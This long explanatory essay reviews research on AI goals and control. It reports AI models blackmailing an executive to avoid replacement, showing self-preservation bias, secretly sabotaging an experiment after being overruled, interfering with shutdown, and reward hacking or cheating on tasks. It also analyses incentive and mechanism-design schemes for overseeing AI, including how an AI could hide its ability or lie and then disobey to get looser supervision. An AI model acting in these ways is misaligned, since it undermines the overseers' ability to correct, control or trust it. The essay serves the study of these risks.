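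Model size had a mixed effect on consistency. In one family of models, the larger ones made more consistent errors on easy questions, but on the hardest questions their errors were about as consistent or less so. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, so they learned the right target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably. Hägele and colleagues therefore expect future AI failures to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

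This is compatible with the findings on preferences. A chess player can want to win every game and still blunder unpredictably in long ones. Mazeika and colleagues measured how well many short answers fit one ranking, while Hägele and colleagues measured what share of the error on a task is random. That share, called error-incoherence, can rise as a system improves. If a small model has a squared bias of 60 and a variance of 40, and a large one has 5 and 10, error-incoherence rises from 40 to 67 percent while total error falls from 100 to 15.

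The two papers point to different futures, and which is more likely depends on whether better systems learn to correct themselves. Averaging several attempts divides the variance by the number of attempts. With a squared bias of 1 and a variance of 4, a single attempt is 80 percent incoherent, while the average of 16 attempts is 20 percent incoherent. An agent acting in the world often can't average its attempts, because some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone. Still, a superintelligence would by definition be very good at planning, which presumably includes checking its own work.

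Hägele and colleagues acknowledge a more important limit, which is that their tasks had clear right answers, so the objective was not misspecified. If it had been, a more capable model would make fewer random mistakes, and its remaining errors would come from the objective. This is the failure Bostrom fears, and they conclude that their results make research on misspecified goals more important.

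### Blackmail in a fictional company

In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, put the goals of 16 models from several developers under threat, which neither of the studies above did. In the main experiment of *Agentic Misalignment*, the model was "Alex", an AI that managed email at a fictional company and had instructions to serve American interests above all. Emails showed that the company was moving away from that goal, that an executive would replace Alex that same day with a system that had opposite goals, and that the executive was having an affair. Anthropic counted how many runs out of 100 ended in blackmail. In another version, Anthropic gave the model no goal and said that the replacement had the same aims but worked better.

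| Model | Assigned goal, replacement with opposite goals | No assigned goal, replacement with the same goals |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | about 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% |

No model blackmailed anyone when it faced neither a threat nor a conflict of goals, so the models were responding to the situation. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 behaved roughly as instrumental convergence predicts, resisting replacement when it would have defeated their assigned goal and almost never otherwise. The result for Claude Opus 4 fits the theory less well, since a machine that cares only about its goal has little reason to resist replacement by a better machine with the same goal. Some models doubted what the emails said about the replacement, and others simply asserted that self-preservation mattered.

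The scenario was also highly artificial. Anthropic's researchers repeatedly rewrote the prompts to make two Claude models misbehave more often, and removed the honest options. The percentages are not estimates of how often an AI office assistant would blackmail someone. Anthropic said at the time that it knew of no such case in real use.

A model might also misbehave because it recognizes that it is being tested and does what the test seems to call for. Anthropic checked this by asking Claude Opus 4 to consider, before acting, whether it was in a test. The model described the situation as real in 21.4 percent of 500 runs. It blackmailed in 55.1 percent of those runs, compared with 6.5 percent of the runs it described as tests. This counts against the idea that it misbehaved only because it recognized a test. But Anthropic did not randomly assign the model's beliefs about whether it was in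 a test, and a model's written reasoning may not reflect what caused its behavior.

Less deliberate role play is a better explanation. In Anthropic's follow-up, *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) suggest that Claude took the prompt for the opening of a dramatic story and continued it as such stories usually go. Its safety training had consisted mostly of conversations, with little about acting on its own, so it fell back on what it had learned from ordinary text, including science fiction. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. Further training on documents about Claude's intended character and on stories about well-behaved AIs cut an experimental model's blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent, although the stories were not about blackmail.

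Training on near-copies of the test reduced misbehavior only from 22 to 15 percent when the examples just showed an AI declining similar temptations. When the examples also gave good reasons for declining, misbehavior fell to about 3 percent. A model can also do well on a well-known test and still misbehave elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on scenarios like those in the test, almost never blackmailed, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than later Claude models did.

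If the models were acting out a story, their behavior is weak evidence about whether they have a lasting desire to survive. The behavior would still matter to the executive, who would receive the same email either way.

Later tests have found different failures. *From 8B to Frontier*, which covered 22 models, found that OpenAI and Anthropic had largely fixed the original problem in their latest models, though the discussion of this finding includes a warning that those models are very good at spotting tests. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for new failures and ran each scenario 20 times per model. In one scenario, a project leader had overruled an AI research assistant's ethical objection to an experiment. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and hid this in 11 of them. Ten of the other eleven models never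 interfered secretly, though several interfered openly.

The AI in that scenario disobeyed in defense of a moral objection, without trying to gain resources. Lynch and colleagues caution that they searched for scenarios in which models fail, and that in 12 of its 20 runs Gemini said it might be in a test. Their other scenarios show that one model's behavior can vary so much between runs that it is hard to describe with one fixed goal. In a story about a company founder hiding a payment to himself, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 helped mislead investors in one run, refused to send them the notice in another, and disobeyed the founder by warning them in a third.

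### Self-preservation without the drama

Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, designed a simpler test. They told a model that it was a system already in use, showed it the scores of a slightly better replacement, and asked whether to switch. Then they gave it the same scores and told it that it was the replacement. Across 1,000 scenarios, they counted how often the model favored whichever system it had been told it was. Thirteen of 23 models did so more than 40 percent of the time. These models emphasized the cost of switching when told they were in use but dismissed it when told they were the replacement.

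The rate of self-preservation bias was 3.5 percent in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 61.3 percent in the more recent GPT-5.2, and both strong and weak models had high rates. More time to reason generally reduced the bias. In one Qwen model, the rate was 76.6 percent for the ordinary version and 33.2 percent for the version trained to reason at length. If clever agents converged on self-preservation, one would expect more reasoning to increase the bias.

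A model that takes on an assigned role would also give these results, just as a lawyer can argue for a tenant one day and a landlord the next without having a stake in either side. The test shows that the role affected the decision, but it can't distinguish a wish to survive from a habit of arguing for whichever role the prompt assigns.

Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, tried to avoid both dramatic scenarios and assigned motives. They gave ten models seven office-like computing jobs, such as submitting a program before a deadline or finishing an analysis before a machine's scheduled shutdown. Each job had an official procedure and a shortcut, such as using someone else's account or interfering with the shutdown. Most versions prohibited the shortcut, though some left the rule vague or allowed it. A program identified shortcuts by checking the state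 of the computer afterwards, so the count did not depend on anyone's interpretation of the model's reasoning.

The models took a shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1 percent. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86. Telling a model that success was critical made little difference, but blocking the official procedure raised the rate by 15.7 percentage points. This is what one would expect of a system that breaks rules as a means to an end, which is all Bostrom's argument requires. A system that has learned to complete its tasks by almost any means would fit that description, even if it had no interest in accounts or running time for their own sake.

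Small differences in wording can have large effects in such tests. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes an experiment in which models solving mathematics problems sometimes overrode a command to shut down, even when explicitly told to allow it. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues note that a later analysis traced much of this behavior to ambiguous instructions. *Lessons from a Chimp* also describes an experiment in which models tampered with a chess game more readily when the researchers told them they could not win by normal play.

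### Cheating on ordinary tasks

Cheating, which researchers call reward hacking, bears more directly on Bostrom's fourth premise because it shows what models do when the check on their work differs from the work's purpose. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, an organization that tests AI systems, describes models that got impossibly high scores by exploiting faults in the scoring. When METR asked the models about this, their answers showed awareness that users would not want it. This is a small example of Bostrom's point that a machine can understand an instruction without being motivated to follow it.

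In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan began publishing the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which compares how often AI agents cheat when given ordinary jobs. It gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, cheating included tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeated its purpose, and crossing a boundary. One agent, told to free up storage space, deleted a large file that another team was still using.

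OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent. The margins of error are wide. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1 percent, with a range of 1.2 to 7.8 percent. But a gap between 0.8 and 62.8 percent on the same tasks is far too large to be noise, so cheating does not follow automatically from capability. Differences in how developers train their models are a likely reason for the gap. A low score could also mean that a model detected that it was being tested, and some of the cheating may be carelessness.

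Models' behavior also depends on the task. The UK AI Security Institute tested models on cybersecurity problems and counted any forbidden or out-of-scope action taken to reach the goal as cheating. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that every model tried to cheat in some runs, including GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6 percent and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8 percent.

Seeing other agents cheat also makes a model more likely to cheat. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. He told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, and 33 percent cheated before seeing anyone else's work. Among those that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated. On a new problem with no examples to copy, 70 percent of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat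 cheated again, compared with 32 percent of those that had seen nothing.

An agent with the fixed goal of getting its work accepted might behave like this, since it would learn from the example what the checkers let through. But most agents also copied a cheat labelled "rejected", which an agent with that goal should avoid, so imitation explains the copying better. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that in July 2026, AI agents under test at OpenAI worked together to improve their scores, against their instructions, and broke into the systems of an outside company, Hugging Face. What this proves is in dispute.

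Some evidence comes from outside laboratories. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 user complaints about misbehaving agents. Overeagerness is the largest named category, at 43 percent, and reward hacking makes up 6 percent. About four-fifths of the incidents did negligible or minor damage, and 3.4 percent did severe damage. Nobody has verified the reports, and we can't calculate how often agents misbehave without knowing how many tasks went well. Still, the reports make it harder to dismiss the whole problem as a product of strange laboratory scenarios.

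### From current models to a superintelligence

The experiments support Bostrom's conclusion as a claim about what could happen. Models given harmless instructions have reasoned that a harmful act would serve a goal, stated that it was wrong, and done it anyway. This behavior did not require malice or an evolved fear of death. These cases are evidence against the view that such behavior could not arise from ordinary training on human text.

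These results are much weaker evidence about how likely a catastrophe is, because other explanations, such as role play, would produce many of the same results. Suppose someone gives a 20 percent chance to the hypothesis that a superintelligence trained by current methods would seek power over people. Suppose also that the blackmail results would be 90 percent likely if the hypothesis were true and 60 percent likely if it were false. The results should then raise the estimate to only about 27 percent. A test whose results role play could not explain would be more informative than many further examples of blackmail.

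Good results have a similar weakness. A model that cheats in 0.8 percent of runs is better to work with than one that cheats in 62.8 percent, but neither has had a realistic chance of taking over anything, so their records can't rule out a treacherous turn. These records are more informative if minor misbehavior leads to more serious misbehavior. Faisal reports Anthropic research from August 2026 in which models that had learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways. Reducing minor cheating might therefore also reduce the larger danger.

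To predict what a more capable system will do, we need to know why the present one behaves as it does. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a real game-playing agent with the same fault as the imaginary apple-picking robot. The agent learned to run to the right because the coin that earned its reward was always there.

Current models seem to have fairly consistent opinions, behave erratically on long tasks, and have aims that depend heavily on their instructions and on what they see others do. If superintelligent systems turn out the same way, Bostrom's picture of an AI with a single, permanent final goal will describe them poorly. They would be harder to predict but not necessarily safer, since a system powerful enough to do permanent damage quickly would need to hold a bad goal only briefly.

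## What changes when control is treated as a problem of incentives?

Developers who can't be sure of an AI system's goals might still control it with incentives, as employers do with workers. A shop owner doesn't need a cashier who loves the shop, as long as the cashier gains more from honesty than from stealing.

Bostrom considered this approach in his 2014 book. According to Danaher's IEET summary, he separates two agency problems. In the first, a sponsor such as a government hires engineers to build a superintelligence and worries that they will serve their own interests. Sponsors can use ordinary methods here, such as background checks and independent auditors, though a project in a race may skimp on them. The second is the control problem, in which the engineers want the machine to serve the project's interests. Bostrom thinks this problem needs new methods. Employers can judge workers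 by their records, but that would not expose a machine planning a treacherous turn, because its record would be excellent.

Bostrom lists "incentive methods" among the ways to limit what an AI does, rather than what goals it has. Danaher finds this classification confusing because some of the methods also involve choosing the AI's goals. A participant in the reading group discussion *Superintelligence 13* gives a clearer definition, in which designers leave the goal alone and change the world so that different actions achieve it.

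In Bostrom's most detailed proposal, designers build an AI that wants only certain secret number sequences, which serve as reward tokens. They create the tokens in advance, hand them out while the AI cooperates, and destroy them if it tries to seize them. The first token provides 99 percent of all the value the AI could ever get, the second provides 99 percent of the remainder, and so on. Suppose the AI has a 2 percent risk of losing the next token if it rebels and a 1 percent risk if it cooperates. If all the tokens together are worth 100, rebelling is worth at most 0.98 × 99 + 1 = 98.02, where the 1 assumes the AI secures every later token. Cooperating is worth 0.99 × 99 = 98.01 from the first token and, if the second is equally safe, nearly another point from that, so the AI cooperates.

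Bostrom doubts this would be reliable. The AI might fear that its operators will change their minds, become incapacitated or fail to recognize good work. If it thinks they are 5 percent likely to withhold the next token, and that it could seize the whole store with only a 3 percent risk of failure, seizing the store is the better bet by the same arithmetic. The operators must also be able to tell whether the AI's work really benefits them.

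Bostrom's pi-calculating machine illustrates a more general weakness of incentives. If destroying people ever served its goal better than cooperating with them, he warned in 2012, "its behavior would instantly take a sinister turn." A cashier may stay honest out of conscience when the security camera is broken, but this machine has no motive except calculating pi. An incentive therefore has to work in every situation the machine may reach, including those it creates itself.

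### Rewards as incomplete contracts

Employers usually state the incentives they offer in a contract. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares a contract to the reward function that developers give an AI. A complete contract would specify what the agent receives for every action in every possible circumstance, but real contracts leave gaps. A promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 looks complete, but it doesn't cover a hurricane that destroys the crop, or peas that arrive rotten.

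People leave such gaps because they can't foresee everything, because drafting takes time, and because courts can't verify some of the facts that matter. AI designers also have limited foresight and time, and they may not know how to express what they want in a form that a machine can learn from. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable", and that designers should look for the best incomplete reward instead of expecting to write a perfect one.

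The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed that when an employer can measure only part of a job, strongly rewarding that part can make the employee do the job worse overall. A school may therefore do better paying teachers a fixed salary than paying them by test scores. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply this idea to a self-driving car. Designers can easily reward speed but not courtesy to other drivers, so they may need to reward speed less strongly than they could.

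Another standard remedy is to sell the business to the agent. A taxi company that can't see how hard a driver works can rent out the cab for a flat fee and let the driver keep the fares. The driver then has a strong reason to work well. The equivalent for an AI would be to give it the true human utility function, which nobody knows how to write down.

Human contracts also work because they rely on much that nobody writes down. Suppose a company pays a worker for each box she carries across a room, and someone puts a vase in her path. Her contract doesn't mention vases, but she walks around it. She knows that if she broke it through carelessness, a court or her employer would treat that as a breach, she could lose her job or her reputation, and she would feel ashamed. Lawyers call such unwritten obligations implied terms. A robot rewarded only for each box would have none of these reasons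 to avoid the vase, so it would go straight through it.

Designers can't fix this by adding a rule against breaking vases. If the boxes contain medical equipment for dying patients, the worker should perhaps break the vase, unless the patients consider it sacred. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore want AI systems to learn to predict what a community would condemn, and to treat that as a penalty.

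Language models have made it much easier to predict what people will condemn, because they were trained on an enormous amount of writing about it. It is harder to guarantee that a model will treat that condemnation as a reason against an action, as METR showed when it caught models cheating.

### How much does a principal lose?

Economists can calculate what imperfect incentives cost. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, give the example of a mine owner who can't see whether a miner works hard. The miner finds either $2,000 or $500 worth of gold, and hard work raises the chance of the larger find from one-third to two-thirds. Without a bonus, the miner shirks and the owner expects $1,000. With a $100 bonus for the larger find, the miner earns about $33 more on average by working hard. If that just covers the effort,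 the miner works hard and the owner expects about $1,433 after paying the bonus.

An owner who could watch the miner would pay $33 for the effort and expect about $1,467. This owner can't watch, and so expects about $33 less, or 2 percent. The miner receives that money as an **agency rent**, extra pay that an agent gets because the principal can't observe everything.

Rauba and colleagues apply this reasoning to systems in which one AI assigns work to others and may not see their documents or reasoning. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) applies both this reasoning and the law that governs human agents to AI assistants.

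In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, the economist Robin Hanson argues that agency theory gives little support to predictions of catastrophe. He was responding to Christiano, who had described a future in which AI systems pursue easily measured goals, such as profits or fewer complaints to the police, and people gradually lose influence over society. Hanson thinks it plausible that what owners lose to their agents grows roughly in line with the value the agents produce. Suppose agents produce 100 and the owner loses 10 percent, keeping 90. If better agents produce 200, the owner keeps 180 at the same rate of loss. The owner would be worse off than before only if the loss exceeded 55 percent.

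Hanson adds that economists usually assume perfectly rational agents and still find modest losses. He imagines a twelve-year-old monarch choosing ministers, and doubts that the child would do worse with cleverer ones. He thinks people who believe AI is radically different must argue for that claim. He also objects to working on the problem long before anyone knows the details, though this objection has less force now that developers have capable AI agents to study.

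Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson searched the economic literature, consulted economists, and replied that economists' models mostly assume away the danger. In nearly all of them, the principal knows every action open to the agent. For example, the mine owner knows that the miner may shirk, but the model doesn't include the possibility that the miner will dig under the owner's house. Bostrom's argument is about actions nobody has anticipated. Carlier and Davidson found only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent. Most models also assume that courts enforce contracts perfectly, and small changes in the models' assumptions can change their results a great deal.

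They also consider agency rent too narrow a measure. If a bodyguard saves his wages, buys a gun and shoots his employer, the measure may count part of his wages but leaves out the shooting. Christiano told them that his scenario didn't require unusually large rents, because AI systems could earn ordinary ones, accumulate influence, and use it later.

Carlier and Davidson think existing models from agency theory provide little evidence for or against disaster, and that new ones could estimate how much AI systems would earn. They also suggest that if people couldn't enforce agreements with AI systems, they would soon notice and stop using those systems. This is somewhat reassuring, but it depends on people noticing while they can still stop.

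Hanson's example of a monarch shows that the models leave out the risk that an agent will take the ruler's throne, not just a percentage of his revenue. Edward V of England was twelve in 1483 when his uncle Richard, who was supposed to protect him, took the throne. One case doesn't prove that able ministers are worse on average, and adult kings lost their thrones too. Hanson's argument is reasonable for delegation under rules that someone can enforce, but much weaker for agents that could overthrow the enforcer.

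### Deterring a rational offender

In 1968 the economist Gary Becker proposed treating a criminal as someone who weighs the gain from a crime against the punishment and the chance of being caught. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies his approach to AI.

Suppose cooperation is worth 10 to a machine, defection is worth 100 if nobody catches it, and the penalty if someone does is 200. If p is the chance of detection, defection is worth (1 − p) × 100 − p × 200 on average. At 30 percent this is 70 − 60 = 10, the same as cooperation. The machine therefore has no reason to defect if the chance of detection is at least 30 percent. In general, it cooperates if

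p ≥ (D − C) / (D + F)

where D is the prize for successful defection, C is the value of cooperation and F is the penalty.

| Prize for defection | Penalty | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 30% |
| 100 | none | 90% |
| 10,000 | 200 | 97.9% |
| 10,000 | none | 99.9% |

In the rows without a penalty, detection still prevents the machine from getting the prize, but nobody can punish it for trying. At a prize of 10,000, even a 90 percent chance of detection doesn't deter the machine, because defection is worth 0.1 × 10,000 = 1,000 and cooperation is worth only 10. People could make cooperation worth 1,000 as well, but only if they had something the machine valued that much.

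A more capable machine may be able to gain more by defecting, hide the defection better, and resist punishment. The penalty also has to matter to the machine. A fine would not deter a machine that has no use for money, and shutdown would not deter one that expects to finish its task first.

### Giving the auditor a reason to check

Someone also has to do the checking. In the model of Agarwal and colleagues, one AI, the solver, answers questions, and another, the auditor, decides whether to send an answer for a more thorough review. The auditor earns a reward for catching a bad answer, but pays for each audit and for each false alarm. If the solver were always honest, the auditor would only lose by auditing and would stop. The solver could then cheat safely, which would make auditing worthwhile again. Neither has a reason to change its behavior only when

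honesty rate = (reward for a catch − cost of an audit) / (reward for a catch + cost of a false alarm)

audit rate = temptation to cheat / cost of getting caught

Suppose the auditor gains 10 for a catch, loses 1 for each audit and loses another 2 for a false alarm. The solver is then honest 9/12, or 75 percent, of the time. If the solver gains 10 by cheating and loses 50 if caught, the auditor checks 20 percent of answers. Doubling the penalty to 100 halves the audit rate to 10 percent but leaves honesty at 75 percent. Raising the auditor's reward for a catch to 100 would increase honesty to 99/102, or about 97 percent.

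Agarwal and colleagues show that this balance is not generally stable when two models learn gradually from each other, so they added a program that adjusts the rewards throughout training. They tested it on a small, 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The solver either wrote a program or declined, and the auditor tried to write a test that would expose a mistake.

The share of samples in which the solver submitted a wrong program fell from 61.9 to 28.6 percent. The share stayed at about 60 percent when the rewards were fixed or there was no auditor in training. On 400 new problems, the solver submitted wrong programs for 56.8 percent, compared with 84 percent for a version trained with fixed rewards. But the solver also declined many more problems and solved fewer. Each method had only one training run, so the exact figures may not be reliable.

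The method aims to set up rewards and checks so that a model does better by being honest, even if it lacks good character. This works best in programming, where a computer can check the code by running it. For a business strategy or a new theory, an AI judge or a debate between AIs would have to decide whether the auditor was right, and that verdict could be wrong. Catalini (2026) describes a growing gap between what AI agents can do and what people can afford to verify. For work they can't afford to verify, developers depend on good behavior carrying over from the tasks they could check. It may not carry over, as Claude Sonnet 4.5's behavior outside the familiar blackmail test showed.

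### How an AI differs from an employee

An AI developer writes the reward and uses it to shape the system's goals, whereas an employer has to work with whatever a job applicant already wants. Agarwal and colleagues accordingly use "incentive" to mean that training makes a behavior more likely, whether or not the model thinks about rewards. Becker's thief still wants the money after leaving prison, but training could in principle remove an AI system's wish to steal. This is a large advantage, though the system may learn something other than what the developer rewarded, as the apple-picking robot did. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that once a system's reward differs from what people want, the system and those people have a conflict of interest, much like a worker and an employer.

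The reward in training also costs the developer nothing, whether it is one point or a million, whereas a mine owner who pays a $100 bonus has $100 less. Much of the economics of employment is about the tradeoff between motivating workers and keeping the profits, which developers don't face in training. The tradeoff would return if people had to bargain with a finished system whose goals required something scarce, such as computing power.

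Developers can copy an AI and test it in ways that no employee would tolerate. An employer can't put the same cashier in front of an open till a thousand times with no memory of the earlier tests. If an AI misbehaves in one run out of 500, a thousand independent test runs have about an 86 percent chance of revealing it at least once. But the tests are informative only if the system can't distinguish them from real work. Copies may also share a fault or cooperate with one another, and Hanson himself lists easy coordination among agents as something that makes agency problems worse.

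The last difference, which favors the AI, is that penalties may stop working on it. A shop owner can rely on penalties throughout a dishonest cashier's career because the cashier, even if cleverer than the owner, is not stronger than the police. An AI might be easy to punish this year but impossible to punish a few years later, after it or its successors have become more capable. Bostrom therefore insists that developers put a method of control in place before a system becomes superintelligent, because afterwards they may have no way to impose one.

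## Can incentives work on an AI whose aims and abilities are hidden?

To set a penalty with Becker's formula, an overseer has to know how much a machine would gain by defecting and how much it would mind the punishment, but developers often know neither. In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, Bergemann and fellow economists ask what incentives can achieve when the designer is unsure what an AI wants, what it can do and what it knows. The economists hope a designer can steer an AI without understanding its neural network, just as an auctioneer can get a good price without understanding the bidders' brains. Their theory requires the AI to act as if it had stable preferences, which today's models do only partly.

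### What an AI can hide and what it can't fake

In this theory, an AI's type consists of its preferences, the actions it can take, its beliefs about the world, and the further information it will get before it acts. The AI knows its type and the designer doesn't, but the designer can ask. "Asking" covers anything the designer observes before deciding what the AI may do, such as test scores, interview answers or its record during a trial period.

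An AI can hide an ability but can't fake one, just as a good pianist can play badly on purpose but someone who can't play won't pass an audition. A high test score therefore proves that the AI has at least that much ability, while a low score proves little. But an AI with harmful aims may be able to fake good ones by answering questions as an AI with good aims would.

The AI first makes its report. The designer's mechanism then returns a recommended plan and a schedule of rewards. After that, the AI learns more about its situation and acts. The rewards may be points, as in training, or permissions. A prohibition is represented mathematically as a reward of minus infinity.

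A designer could invent endless tests, interviews and trial periods. The **revelation principle**, a standard result in economics that Bergemann and colleagues extend to this setting, makes the search manageable. If any mechanism can produce an outcome, so can a simple one in which the AI reports its type, receives instructions, and does best by reporting honestly and obeying.

To prove this, suppose that an AI of type A does best on some complicated test by scoring 60 and then asking for a small budget. The designer drops the test and instead asks the AI its type. An AI that answers "type A" gets exactly what the score of 60 and the small request would have earned it. If it claims to be type B, it gets what it could have had by acting like a type B in the test. It had already turned that option down, so it gains nothing by lying. The proof requires that a more capable AI can do anything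 in the test that a less capable one can, which is true because an AI can conceal its ability.

The principle doesn't guarantee a good outcome. To make honesty the best choice, the designer has to offer an honest AI at least as much as it could get by lying, and that may mean giving up a lot.

### Lying and then disobeying

Someone who bids in an auction only has to report honestly, because the auctioneer then hands over the goods. An AI reports and then acts for itself, so it can also disobey. Suppose a designer supervises an AI closely if it admits to being very able, and loosely if it seems weak. The able AI's payoffs might be:

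| | Follows the recommended plan | Disobeys |
|---|---|---|
| Reports its ability honestly | 5 | 2 |
| Hides its ability | 4 | 9 |

The AI loses one point if it only lies and three if it only disobeys. But it gains four if it hides its ability and then uses it to disobey under loose supervision. A designer who checked lying and disobedience separately would find nothing wrong, so a mechanism has to deter the combination as well.

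Incentives can't produce every behavior, even when the designer knows the AI's type. Suppose an AI decides which patients get a drug, and the designer wants only sick patients treated but can see only who got the drug, not who was sick. If the AI values treating a sick patient at 6 and a healthy one at 2, a fine of 4 per treatment works, because the AI still gains 2 by treating a sick patient but would lose 2 by treating a healthy one. If it instead values treating a sick patient at 2 and a healthy one at 6, no fine works, because any fine large enough to stop it from treating healthy patients also stops it from treating sick ones. Bergemann and colleagues prove a general test for which behavior incentives can produce, covering the AI's reports as well as its actions.

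A designer who could see each patient's true condition could set a reward or penalty for every combination of action and condition, and get exactly the right behavior. That would amount to a complete contract, which Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think nobody can write.

### Capping a biased AI

Most of the paper's examples use one small model. An AI chooses a number a, and the right number is θ (theta), which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The AI can see θ but the human can't. The human loses (a − θ)², so large mistakes are much worse than small ones. The AI would like to choose θ + b, where b is its bias.

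Suppose an AI buys advertising for a company. The right amount to spend is high on some days and close to zero on others. The AI knows the right amount but always wants to spend $250 more, so b is 0.25 if 1 stands for $1,000 a day. The company can't see the right amount, but it can set a spending limit.

| Arrangement | Average loss |
|---|---|
| No AI, always spend 0.5 | 0.083 |
| AI with no cap | 0.0625 |
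| AI with a cap of 0.75 | 0.042 |

With no cap, the AI overspends by 0.25 every day, so the average squared error is 0.25², or 0.0625. The cap changes nothing on the half of days when θ is below 0.5, and those days contribute 0.031 to the average. On the other days the AI spends exactly 0.75, and those days contribute only 0.010. When θ is 0.6, for example, the AI wants to spend 0.85, and the cap cuts its error from 0.25 to 0.15.

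For any bias b up to one-half, the best cap in this model is 1 − b. With a bias of 0.25, the cap is 0.75, and the largest error it can cause is to hold spending 0.25 too low, on a day when the company should spend the full $1,000. That error is as large as the AI's usual overspend, so a tighter cap would sometimes cause a bigger error than the one it prevents.

Caps make it worthwhile to use AIs that would otherwise be too biased. Without a cap, the AI beats a fixed guess only if its bias is below about 0.29, but the best cap raises that limit to 0.5. With a different method, *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) similarly concludes that it can be rational to delegate particular kinds of problem to a moderately misaligned AI that knows more or can do more than people, but that delegating every decision requires near-perfect alignment.

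### When the designer doesn't know the AI's ability

Let c be the largest action an AI can take, such as the biggest advertising campaign it can run. The designer tests the AI, then chooses a cap based on its score. Bergemann and colleagues assume that the designer knows how bias depends on ability but not how able this AI is.

If bias falls with ability, testing works as well as full knowledge. For example, if an AI of ability c has bias b = 0.5 − 0.4c, an AI of ability 1.0 has a bias of 0.10 and should get a cap of 0.90, while one of ability 0.9 has a bias of 0.14 and should get a cap of 0.86. The weaker AI would prefer the looser cap but can't pass the test for it, and the stronger one has no reason to do badly on purpose.

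The same approach fails if bias rises with ability. If bias is b = 0.4c − 0.1, where c is ability, an AI of ability 1.0 has a bias of 0.30 and should get a cap of 0.70, while an AI of ability 0.9 has a bias of 0.26 and should get a cap of 0.74. The abler AI can spend more by posing as the weaker one, so if the designer offers these two caps, both AIs will score low. To prevent this, caps must never fall as scores rise. But the designer wants the abler AI to have the lower cap, so the best available choice is to give both the same cap, about 0.72 if the two AIs are equally likely, which makes testing them unnecessary.

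Not knowing adds very little to the average loss in this case, because the two biases are so close. The loss is 0.0492 with the common cap and 0.0491 with full knowledge. The difference is larger when the AIs differ more. If the more able AI has a bias of 0.5 and the weaker one (of ability 0.95) has a bias of 0.05, the average loss is 0.043 with full knowledge and 0.055 with the best common cap. A designer who trusted the test and gave the apparently weak AI a cap of 0.95 would lose 0.078.

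Bias could also rise with ability and then fall, if a fairly powerful AI were badly biased but a very powerful one were well aligned. The best policy is then to give AIs of middling ability the same cap and let the most able earn a looser one by proving what they can do.

Developers don't know which of these cases they are in. Gray Swan's cheating rates don't settle the question, since they seem to depend heavily on how each company trains its models. Safety policies that tie an AI's permissions to its test results are sound if ability and good aims go together. If they don't, a policy that relaxes the rules for low scorers rewards the AIs that developers should worry about most.

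### Better alignment or better understanding?

Developers can try to make an AI less biased, or try to learn more precisely how biased it is. Bergemann and colleagues compare the two in a version of the model where every AI is fully able and any AI can imitate any other. They use "interpretability" for how narrow the designer's uncertainty about the bias is. If the average bias is m and its standard deviation (a measure of spread) is s, the best cap is

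1 − √(m² + s²)

provided that no possible bias is larger than this cap. Offering the AI a choice of permissions does no better. A known bias of 0.3 and an even chance of 0.06 or 0.42 both lead to a cap of 0.70, so for setting the cap, spread and average bias are interchangeable.

Progress on one of the two makes progress on the other more valuable, so they are not interchangeable. The table gives the human's loss under the best cap.

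| | Bias is 0.1 above or below average, with equal chances | Bias is known exactly |
|---|---|---|
| Average bias 0.3 | 0.0549 | 0.0540 |
| Average bias 0.1 | 0.0154 | 0.0087 |

Removing the uncertainty about the AI's bias saves 0.0009 when the average bias is 0.3 and 0.0068 when it is 0.1, more than seven times as much. A badly biased AI is under a tight cap anyway, so knowing its bias precisely changes little. A well-aligned AI has more freedom, so it matters more whether its bias is low enough to justify that freedom.

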